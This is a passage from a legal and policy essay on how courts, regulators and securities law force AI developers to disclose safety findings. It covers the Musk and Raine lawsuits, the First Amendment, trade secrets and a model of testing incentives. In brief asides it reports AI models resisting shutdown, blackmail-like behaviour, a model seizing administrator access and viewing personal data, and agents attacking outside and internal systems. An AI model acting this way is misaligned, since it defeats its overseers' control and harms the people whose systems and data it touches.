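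The trial dealt with safety only where it bore on OpenAI's mission. ABC News reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers before the jurors arrived, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also limited the testimony of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Musk's witnesses, after OpenAI objected. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s only expert witness at the OpenAI trial*, Russell's larger fears about uncontrolled AI therefore never came up in open court. These limits were reasonable in a case about a charity, but they meant that nobody could use the trial for a general inquiry into OpenAI's models.

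The most specific testimony about safety came from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, who said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell didn't consider the model a huge risk but thought the company needed to set a strong precedent for following its own safety processes. According to Piedmont Exedra, she was one of three witnesses that day, including a board member who had voted to fire Altman, who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

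This is useful evidence because a system card would probably not mention it. But the trial mostly confirmed what journalists had reported in 2024. The episode also involved an older model and is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews models now.

OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to admit that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk admitted he didn't know what "safety cards" are, even though xAI publishes them, and that OpenAI's lawyer produced documents contradicting other parts of his testimony. Discovery and cross-examination can embarrass the person who sued as well as the defendant, which may make AI companies more hesitant to sue each other.

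Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May. Nobody asked the jurors to decide whether OpenAI's safety testing was good enough, so the verdict isn't evidence either way.

#### Raine and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, and his parents had some of the chats before they sued. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in those conversations, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. If that last figure is right, OpenAI had automated warnings about Adam, though it would still be unclear whether any employee saw them.

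The family also alleges that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (complaint, quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). The family could test this allegation directly through discovery, because OpenAI should have schedules and messages from the weeks before the release. The family's *First Amended Complaint* includes a claim for failure to warn, which makes what OpenAI knew about the danger especially relevant.

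That amended complaint, from October 2025, changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) writes. The family now alleges that OpenAI twice weakened ChatGPT's suicide safeguards in the months before Adam's death in order to keep users engaged. According to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuit against OpenAI alleges ChatGPT relaxed safeguards before teen’s death* (2025), the claims come from the Model Spec, a document that OpenAI publishes to explain how it wants its models to behave, so the family didn't need discovery to make them. Comparing versions of the document can show that the instructions changed, but the family would need internal records or testimony to prove that engagement was the reason.

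OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence it cited publicly, and later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. OpenAI may well have been trying to protect Adam's privacy, but in both this case and Tumbler Ridge, the people suing wanted more of the chats made public than the company did.

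In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 others for pretrial purposes. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The order also paused all 12 cases and barred discovery motions until a trial judge took over. The Raines risked delay, since their case was among the oldest. The lawyers who had asked for coordination expected discovery to involve terabytes of data and many depositions of company employees, which would be wasteful to repeat in each case. Coordination also gives one judge considerable influence over what the public sees, because a single protective order could cover the documents in every case.

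The coordinated cases were still pending in October, when lawyers filed more cases that they expected to be added. In a separate but related federal suit, a man's estate claims that ChatGPT drove him to kill his mother and himself. In April 2026, a judge let that suit continue alongside a state case by the mother's estate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). The judge didn't decide whether the claim was true.

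#### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Those eight filed separately, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main accusation as that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

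The suits rely heavily on what was already public. The states cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They use OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack to support their claims about the risk of rogue agents. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests agents. These complaints are better evidence of how states use published safety findings than of anything new about OpenAI's conduct.

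OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. If the suits reach discovery, nine state courts could rule separately on confidentiality, and one judge might unseal a document that another would have kept sealed.

### Who can sue, and over what

Lawsuits can reveal candid records that no reporting law would capture. An engineer's warning to a colleague, or an executive's reply, can show whether a company understood a risk before it released a model. The company wouldn't put those messages in a transparency report, and regulators wouldn't learn about them from a polished summary.

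But a lawsuit requires a legal claim, which usually means something has already gone wrong. In the earlier pathogen test example, nobody has misused the model, so no victim can sue and obtain the results. Even after a disaster, the evidence can take a long time to become public. If the Tumbler Ridge logs come out on schedule, the public will see them in court records ten months after the shooting and about 18 months after OpenAI banned the first account.

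The new state AI laws do little to expand who can sue. New York's legislature specified that the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so members of the public can't sue a developer for violating it. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to leave penalties to the state's attorney general. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. But a researcher who suspects that a transparency report is misleading generally can't use these laws to obtain the test results behind it.

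There are good reasons to limit who can sue. If anyone could sue over any flaw in a transparency report, competitors and opportunistic lawyers would probably file a lot of weak cases, and developers would publish as little as the law allowed. But these limits leave enforcement to a few public officials with many other priorities. Otherwise, the public has to rely on someone who has both a claim and the money to pursue it, as when jurors heard about OpenAI's safety board because a billionaire competitor sued over a charity.

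### Should judges limit secrecy when safety is at stake?

The argument for limits on secrecy is clearest when people are still using the product. If a company settles with one injured family and keeps the evidence secret, other users face the same danger, the next family's lawyers have to find the evidence again, and regulators may remain unaware of it. Lawyers suing DuPont obtained internal documents that changed what the public and the government knew about a toxic chemical, and court filings have made some of Meta's internal research public. Even a rare fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could hurt many people before a second case reached discovery. Taxpayers also fund the courts, so it seems odd for a company to use the courts to keep a public danger secret.

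Defenders of protective orders reply that discovery forces people to hand over private material even if they have done nothing wrong. An internal message may be mistaken, or one side may quote it without the reply that explains it. Companies produce documents more readily when they know the documents will stay confidential. Without that assurance, they would fight over every request, which hurts plaintiffs with less money. AI cases add two stronger reasons for caution. Chat logs contain intimate details about people who never agreed to be part of a lawsuit, and a document that explains how someone bypassed a safeguard could help others do the same.

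Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, a compromise dating from 1990, bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable. The definition includes products, but only if they have "caused" injury and are likely to cause more. A chatbot that had contributed to a death might qualify, but a near miss or an alarming test result probably wouldn't. This leaves much the same gap as California's rules on incident reporting. Texas has a presumption of openness that can cover some unfiled documents about public health or safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal law, without success.

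For AI, a more modest rule could prevent much of the harm. Judges could add an exception to every protective order, letting either side give a regulator evidence of a continuing danger under the same confidentiality terms. Those terms would protect users' privacy and keep dangerous instructions from the public. Companies might still contest more requests for documents, since a regulator could act on what it received. But the current rules are harder to defend, because a family's lawyers can read that a safeguard is failing and be forbidden to tell the officials who could act on it.

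## How do older laws widen or limit the duty to tell the public?

Most of the suits against OpenAI rest on laws much older than the frontier AI statutes. Product liability, consumer protection and securities law can each require a company to reveal a danger that SB 53 lets it withhold, though they punish misleading statements more readily than silence. By contrast, free-speech and trade-secret law limit what a government can force a company to publish, but leave the government more room to demand the same information in confidence.

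### The duty to warn users

In most American states, a company that sells a product must warn people about dangers it knows of or should know of, unless they are obvious, if a reasonable warning would make the product safer. The duty has no minimum number of computing operations or deaths, so it covers small companies and small harms. But courts generally enforce it only after someone gets hurt, and the injured person usually has to show that a warning would have prevented or reduced the injury.

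A developer can reply that a chatbot isn't a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it to decide which mushrooms to eat. A chatbot that gives bad advice about mushrooms looks rather similar. But in May 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims about how the company had designed its app, while excluding claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under that approach, a developer might have to warn users that its safeguards fail in long conversations, even if it isn't liable for every false statement the model makes.

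The duty can also continue after the sale. The American Law Institute publishes an influential summary of product liability law, which calls for a seller to warn existing customers when a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger.
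- It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them.

Not every state has adopted this rule. A company that sold lawnmowers 20 years ago may not know who owns them now. But an AI developer can show every user a message at the next login, so it would struggle to argue that a warning was impractical.

Warnings are much less useful against the worst dangers. A parent who learns that a chatbot's safeguards weaken over time can take the phone away. But telling users that a model can help design a pathogen protects nobody, because the likely victims are strangers who can't do anything about it, and one of the users may want to make one.

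The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI as products. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### Would telling a regulator be enough?

Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The rule makes sense because the doctor knows the patient, decides whether to prescribe the drug and can pass the warning on. It does not apply when nobody performs that role. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he had received at a mass clinic, and a federal appeals court ruled that the manufacturer should have made sure the warning reached the people taking it.

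Some AI developers have a similar intermediary. If a hospital builds a tool on a developer's model, the developer could warn the hospital and reasonably expect it to tell its staff. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument for raw-material suppliers in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016).

Warning a regulator is a poor substitute for warning the doctor or the hospital. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), a patient argued that the maker of a medical pump had failed to warn him because it hadn't reported problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Arizona's Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the FDA had no obligation to pass such reports on to patients. By the same reasoning, a report to the agency presumably wouldn't count as a warning to the patient. That reasoning applies even more strongly to Cal OES, which must withhold developers' incident reports from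 people who file public-records requests.

A regulator's approval may not protect a company from liability. Diana Levine lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug whose label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court upheld her verdict against the drug's maker in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), because drug makers remain responsible for their own labels.

One situation in which telling the government might be enough is when the regulator forbids the warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that federal law can block a failure-to-warn claim if the company fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and the FDA refused to allow it. By analogy, a developer would have a good defense if a federal agency lawfully prohibited it from describing a biological danger.

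The other is when the government can protect the potential victim directly. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, and that notifying the police might sometimes satisfy this duty. Families in Tumbler Ridge could make a similar argument about OpenAI's decision not to call the police. But *Tarasoff* depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI denies having had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case.

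### Silence and half-truths

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers deceptively or unfairly. A practice is deceptive if it's likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC could act against a developer that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

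A literally true statement can be deceptive if it omits a fact that changes its meaning. If Anthropic had called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model without adding that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, customers could reasonably have concluded that the model was safer than the company believed.

Complete silence is harder to attack as deception. International Harvester, a farm equipment maker, knew that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the fuel cap. The spray had seriously burned several people, at least one fatally. In 1984, the FTC declined to call the company's silence deceptive, because buyers have countless unspoken assumptions about a product and a seller can't correct all of them. It found the silence unfair instead.

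A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. If a developer knew its chatbot was encouraging suicide and told nobody, its silence could well be unfair, because users can't avoid a fault they don't know about and a warning takes little effort. Failing to disclose an alarming test result is a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that injury was likely, and many of the dangers that frontier AI frameworks cover are severe but improbable.

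The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of these broad rules. But it can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The answers go to the agency, which may later publish its own findings. State consumer laws often carry penalties for a first offense, which may be one reason the attorneys general suing OpenAI rely on them.

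### What investors are entitled to know

Securities law requires companies to disclose many facts that are material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. When an event may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its magnitude. Suppose a company worth $500 billion finds a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, which most investors would ignore. If the disaster would destroy the company, the expected loss is $5 billion, and investors would probably want to know.

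Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a disaster that did $5 trillion of damage to the world would be no more material to them than one that merely bankrupted the company. Materiality therefore leaves out most of the harm in the cases that worry people most.

Even a listed company doesn't have to announce every material fact immediately, but it must file a public report on a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It can't unreasonably delay that decision. According to Merken and Scarcella, the report must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. The US attorney general can delay publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

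The rule is a poor fit for rogue agents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident by the threat to the company's own systems and the information on them. If a listed company's agents attacked another business, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that might not count as an incident. OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which is closer to the definition, but a company could still decide that the damage was too small to be material.

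Companies have rarely used these reports to announce problems with AI. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related reports of major events that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals and financial results. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to require prompt reports of material AI incidents and a regular section on AI risks in annual reports. Companies would report effects on customers, operations and finances instead of "abstract" capabilities, which they see as an advantage. That would give investors more useful information, but it would leave out the pathogen result in the earlier example.

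The Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) limited shareholders' power to sue over a company's silence. Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulfur fuel oil, and it hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. Its shares fell about 41% after it revealed that its storage business had declined. An investor argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the limit. The justices ruled unanimously that shareholders can't sue under the main antifraud rule for a pure omission, even if the company had a duty to disclose. Shareholders can still sue over a half-truth, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules.

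A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter standard. Buyers can sue if its registration statement omits a material fact that the law required it to include, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A warning that something "could" happen may also be misleading if it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let investors sue Alphabet over such a warning, after Google had kept quiet about a flaw that exposed users' data.

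### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic faced that stricter standard when it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. It listed on Nasdaq the following month and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so it now also has a listed company's continuing duties.

In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models may develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

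Some passages describe events that have already happened. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company discloses that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. The company also says that in one of the break-ins during its hacking tests, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.

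Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This statement may be accurate, but it is more reassuring than the company's September finding of biased reasoning in such incidents. An investor would get a fuller picture by reading both.

The passages on the risks of internal use are more useful to the public, because SB 53 keeps developers' summaries of those risks confidential. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Claude models write much of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its safety research. Models that misbehaved could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also concedes that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives. The passages Nolan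 quotes contain no test results or probabilities, so readers can't use them to judge how serious these risks are.

Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both reactions are understandable, because the company has to use the same document to warn investors and sell them shares. The filing's length alone is little evidence of frankness, since a company's lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect it from later lawsuits.

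Chakravorti (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, which complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Anthropic's comments on insurance show why the risks to investors and the public can differ. Nolan reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any cost that remained after the insurance and the company's own money ran out.

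Anthropic also tells investors that its openness is a risk. It warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors", according to *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026).

### Can a state force a company to publish?

The First Amendment protects companies from censorship and from some demands to speak. When a law requires particular statements, courts normally uphold it only if the government has a compelling reason and the law is narrowly designed to serve it. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny.

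Courts often apply an easier test to commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention those costs. A state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

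Courts then had to decide what counts as uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy centers opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded abortions. The majority refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

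The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content, and the attorney general had to publish the reports. The court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on contested political questions.

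Parts of SB 53 would fare differently under these rulings. A model's release date and supported languages are plainly factual. The description of a company's safety procedures should also be fairly easy to defend, and the statute defines catastrophic risk itself, so a developer doesn't have to take a public position on what the term means. The summary of a risk assessment is more vulnerable because it includes predictions, and people disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. California could reply that a company's tests of its own product are exactly the sort of safety information that states can still require companies to disclose after *NIFLA*.

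A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure somewhat weakens the state's position. The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report their own greenhouse emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The court held that the blocked requirements likely violated the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). Like a climate-risk report, a summary of catastrophic risk asks a company to assess an uncertain future. But the danger it covers comes from the company's own product and threatens other people, whereas the climate reports concerned risks to the company's finances.

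No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. The closest pending case is xAI's suit against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in late 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports that the company called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that also compelled it to speak. xAI sued separately over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026.

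In March, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On appeal, California argues that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the state. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help the public get accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

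The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and hadn't published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A list of data sources is more factual than a risk assessment, so if the court rejects the requirement to disclose data sources, SB 53's transparency reports will be very hard to defend. A victory for California would help protect the factual parts of SB 53 but wouldn't settle whether the state can demand the risk summaries.

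### Does confidentiality change the test?

A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a requirement to tell the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the SEC which shares it held. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the First Amendment claim, emphasizing that the agency was the only audience and needed the information to do its job. The court left open what would happen if the SEC published the holdings. If courts applied strict scrutiny to every government demand for facts, it would be nearly impossible to require tax returns or carry out safety inspections.

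A state can't justify every demand for information by promising to keep it confidential. California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), because it could deter people from supporting controversial causes and the state rarely used the lists to investigate fraud. The state had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A developer has no comparable donors to protect, but the case suggests that a state should be able to show that it reads the reports it demands and keeps them secure.

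SB 53's requirements for incident reports and internal-use summaries are therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than its requirement for transparency reports. If a court struck down the requirement to publish risk summaries, Cal OES could still receive its confidential documents, but the public would lose some of the information it gets now.

A state could try to avoid compelled-speech objections by collecting the facts confidentially and publishing its own account. The developer's objection would be weaker because it wouldn't have to say anything to the public, but it could still object that the state had revealed its trade secrets.

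### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, which the government can't take without paying the owner.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and later objected when Congress allowed the agency to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court based its decision on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing that data could be a taking that required compensation. After 1978, Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the agency to disclose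 it.

If California repealed its public-records exemption, developers could argue that they had relied on it, at least for reports they had already filed. A legislature that wants to publish incident reports later would therefore be wise to say so before it collects them.

Developers would still have to show that the reports contained trade secrets, and unfavorable findings alone don't qualify. The *Monsanto* majority explained in a footnote that a company has no claim if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it. The company loses those sales because customers value the product less, not because a competitor has learned how to copy it. By that reasoning, the fact that a model helped a tester with a pathogen isn't a trade secret, though the method the company used to train or test the model might be.

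Courts give detailed recipes more protection. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) as an unconstitutional taking. But a company has to identify the secret it would lose. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI's property claim over its training data too abstract.

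Developers also hold confidential information that belongs to others. Martinez points out in the *American University Business Law Review* that a risk assessment may contain data that a developer licensed under a nondisclosure agreement. SB 53 allows redactions in published documents, but apparently not in what developers send the state. Nondisclosure agreements usually exempt disclosures that the law requires. That exemption may not cover voluntary disclosures, such as a report about an incident below the legal threshold, so Martinez recommends rewriting the agreements to allow safety disclosures explicitly.

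### What a records request can obtain

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing information a company was required to submit would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store received in food stamps. Commercial information is now confidential at least when the company normally keeps it private and the government has assured the company that it will stay private. The justices didn't decide whether that assurance is necessary.

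This makes it easier for an agency to withhold a safety finding. A journalist might ask the State Department for Anthropic's notice about the visa applications. The department couldn't treat details Anthropic had already published as confidential, but it might be able to withhold the rest. To do so, it would also have to reasonably foresee harm from the release, a requirement Congress added in 2016. If it decided to release the notice anyway, Anthropic could ask a court to stop it.

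Unlike the American exemption, European law lets a requester win by showing that the public urgently needs the information. Someone who asks the Commission for a Model Report can argue that an "overriding public interest" outweighs the developer's commercial interests. They would have to make that case without having seen the report, and the Commission can also refuse if disclosure would endanger public security.

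## Does a duty to disclose discourage companies from looking?

Disclosure laws, records requests and subpoenas only work on findings that exist. A company that expects to have to reveal bad results may skip the test or run an easier one. If enough companies did that, a duty to disclose could leave the public knowing less about dangerous products than before. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer goods. More recently, lawsuits against Meta have revealed how it handled research that could hurt it in court.

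### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal bad results even if no law makes them. Suppose three companies test their products for safety and score 90, 70 and 50, and buyers know that every company has a score. If all three keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 70, so the company with 90 does better by publishing. Buyers then assume that the two silent companies average 60, so the company with 70 publishes too. Only the worst company still keeps quiet, and buyers can infer that it scored lowest.

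This argument holds only if buyers know that the company has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when they don't, a company with a bad result can stay silent and pass for an untested one. Buyers can't tell which it is, so they lower their opinion of it less than they would if they knew it was hiding something. Buyers also need to be suspicious. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small fraction of buyers who always assume a product is safe gives companies less reason to disclose.

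How well this works for AI depends on the test. Readers of system cards expect results on hacking and biological weapons, so they would notice if a developer left either out, but not if it left out a test they had never heard of.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) treats testing as a choice. In its model, companies don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out, and testing costs some companies less than others. More of them test when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about a bad result and because, if they don't test, buyers will suspect them of hiding one.

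More companies test when publication is voluntary than when it is mandatory, but the additional results that buyers see are all good ones. Under a mandatory rule, buyers learn the result of every test that companies run. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can leave society better off, and they couldn't find a simple way to tell in advance which one will.

For a drug or a car, additional good news is valuable because people who were needlessly afraid of a safe product can start buying it. It is much less valuable for catastrophic risks from AI, where people mainly need the bad news. The economic model also assumes that buyers suffer the harm themselves, so they pay less for a product they think is dangerous. If an AI system helps someone attack strangers, its paying customers may not care very much, and the market will do less to encourage testing under either rule. But the economic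 model also leaves out a company's ability to fix what it finds, which may be the biggest benefit of private testing.

### A worked example

A simple example that ignores lawsuits shows how the incentives work. A test costs 2, and a product has a 0.8 chance of being safe. Buyers pay 100 for a product they know is safe and 50 for one they know is dangerous. If they know nobody has tested it, they pay the average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90.

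If the company must publish every result, testing earns it an average of 88, which is 90 minus the test's cost of 2. The company therefore chooses not to test, which earns it 90 because buyers can take its silence to mean that there was no test.

Now suppose that publication is voluntary and buyers can't see whether the company ran a test. The price of a product with no published result depends on what buyers expect:

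- If they expect no test, they pay 90. A company that secretly tests will publish a good result and get 100, or hide a bad one and get 90. On average it earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 2 = 96, which beats 90, so the company tests and the buyers were wrong.
- If they expect a test, they assume that a silent company failed it and pay 50. Testing earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 88, and not testing earns only 50. The company tests and the buyers were right.

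Testing is therefore the only stable outcome. For a company to test only some of the time, testing and not testing would have to be equally profitable. That would require buyers to pay 97.5 for an unlabeled product, and they never pay more than 90.

The company earns 88, less than the 90 it would earn under mandatory publication. It would like to promise buyers that it won't test, but they can't check. Buyers can identify every dangerous product, because any company that keeps quiet must have failed the test.

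Buyers lose that advantage if some companies can't afford to test. Suppose half can't. Then five in six of the products with no published result are untested and one in six has failed, so buyers pay about 83. A company that knows its product is dangerous gets 83 instead of 50 by withholding the result, as Dye's argument predicts, while companies that never tested get 83 instead of 90.

Suppose again that every company can afford the test, but must now report bad results to a regulator in confidence. Each report costs the company *r*, which might come from paperwork, a delayed release or an investigation. One test in five goes badly, so the duty reduces the average return from testing by 0.2*r*. If buyers expect no test, secretly testing now earns 96 − 0.2*r*, which is more than 90 as long as *r* is below 30. If buyers expect a test, testing earns 88 − 0.2*r*, which is more than 50 as long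 as *r* is below 190. Testing remains the only stable outcome while *r* is below 30. Between 30 and 190, companies may settle into testing or not testing, depending on what buyers expect. Above 190, they don't test.

| Rule | What buyers expect | Testing earns | Not testing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish every result | No test, if the company is silent | 88 | 90 |
| Voluntary publication | No test | 96 | 90 |
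| Voluntary publication | A test | 88 | 50 |
| Voluntary publication, confidential report of bad results | No test | 96 − 0.2*r* | 90 |
| Voluntary publication, confidential report of bad results | A test | 88 − 0.2*r* | 50 |
| Must test and publish | A test | 88 | Not allowed |

A requirement to test changes the answer, because the company can no longer earn 90 by skipping the test. It earns 88 whether or not it has to publish, so a government can demand publication without discouraging testing. The confidential report still costs the company money, but *r* no longer affects whether it tests. This assumes that the government can enforce the requirement and knows which test to ask for.

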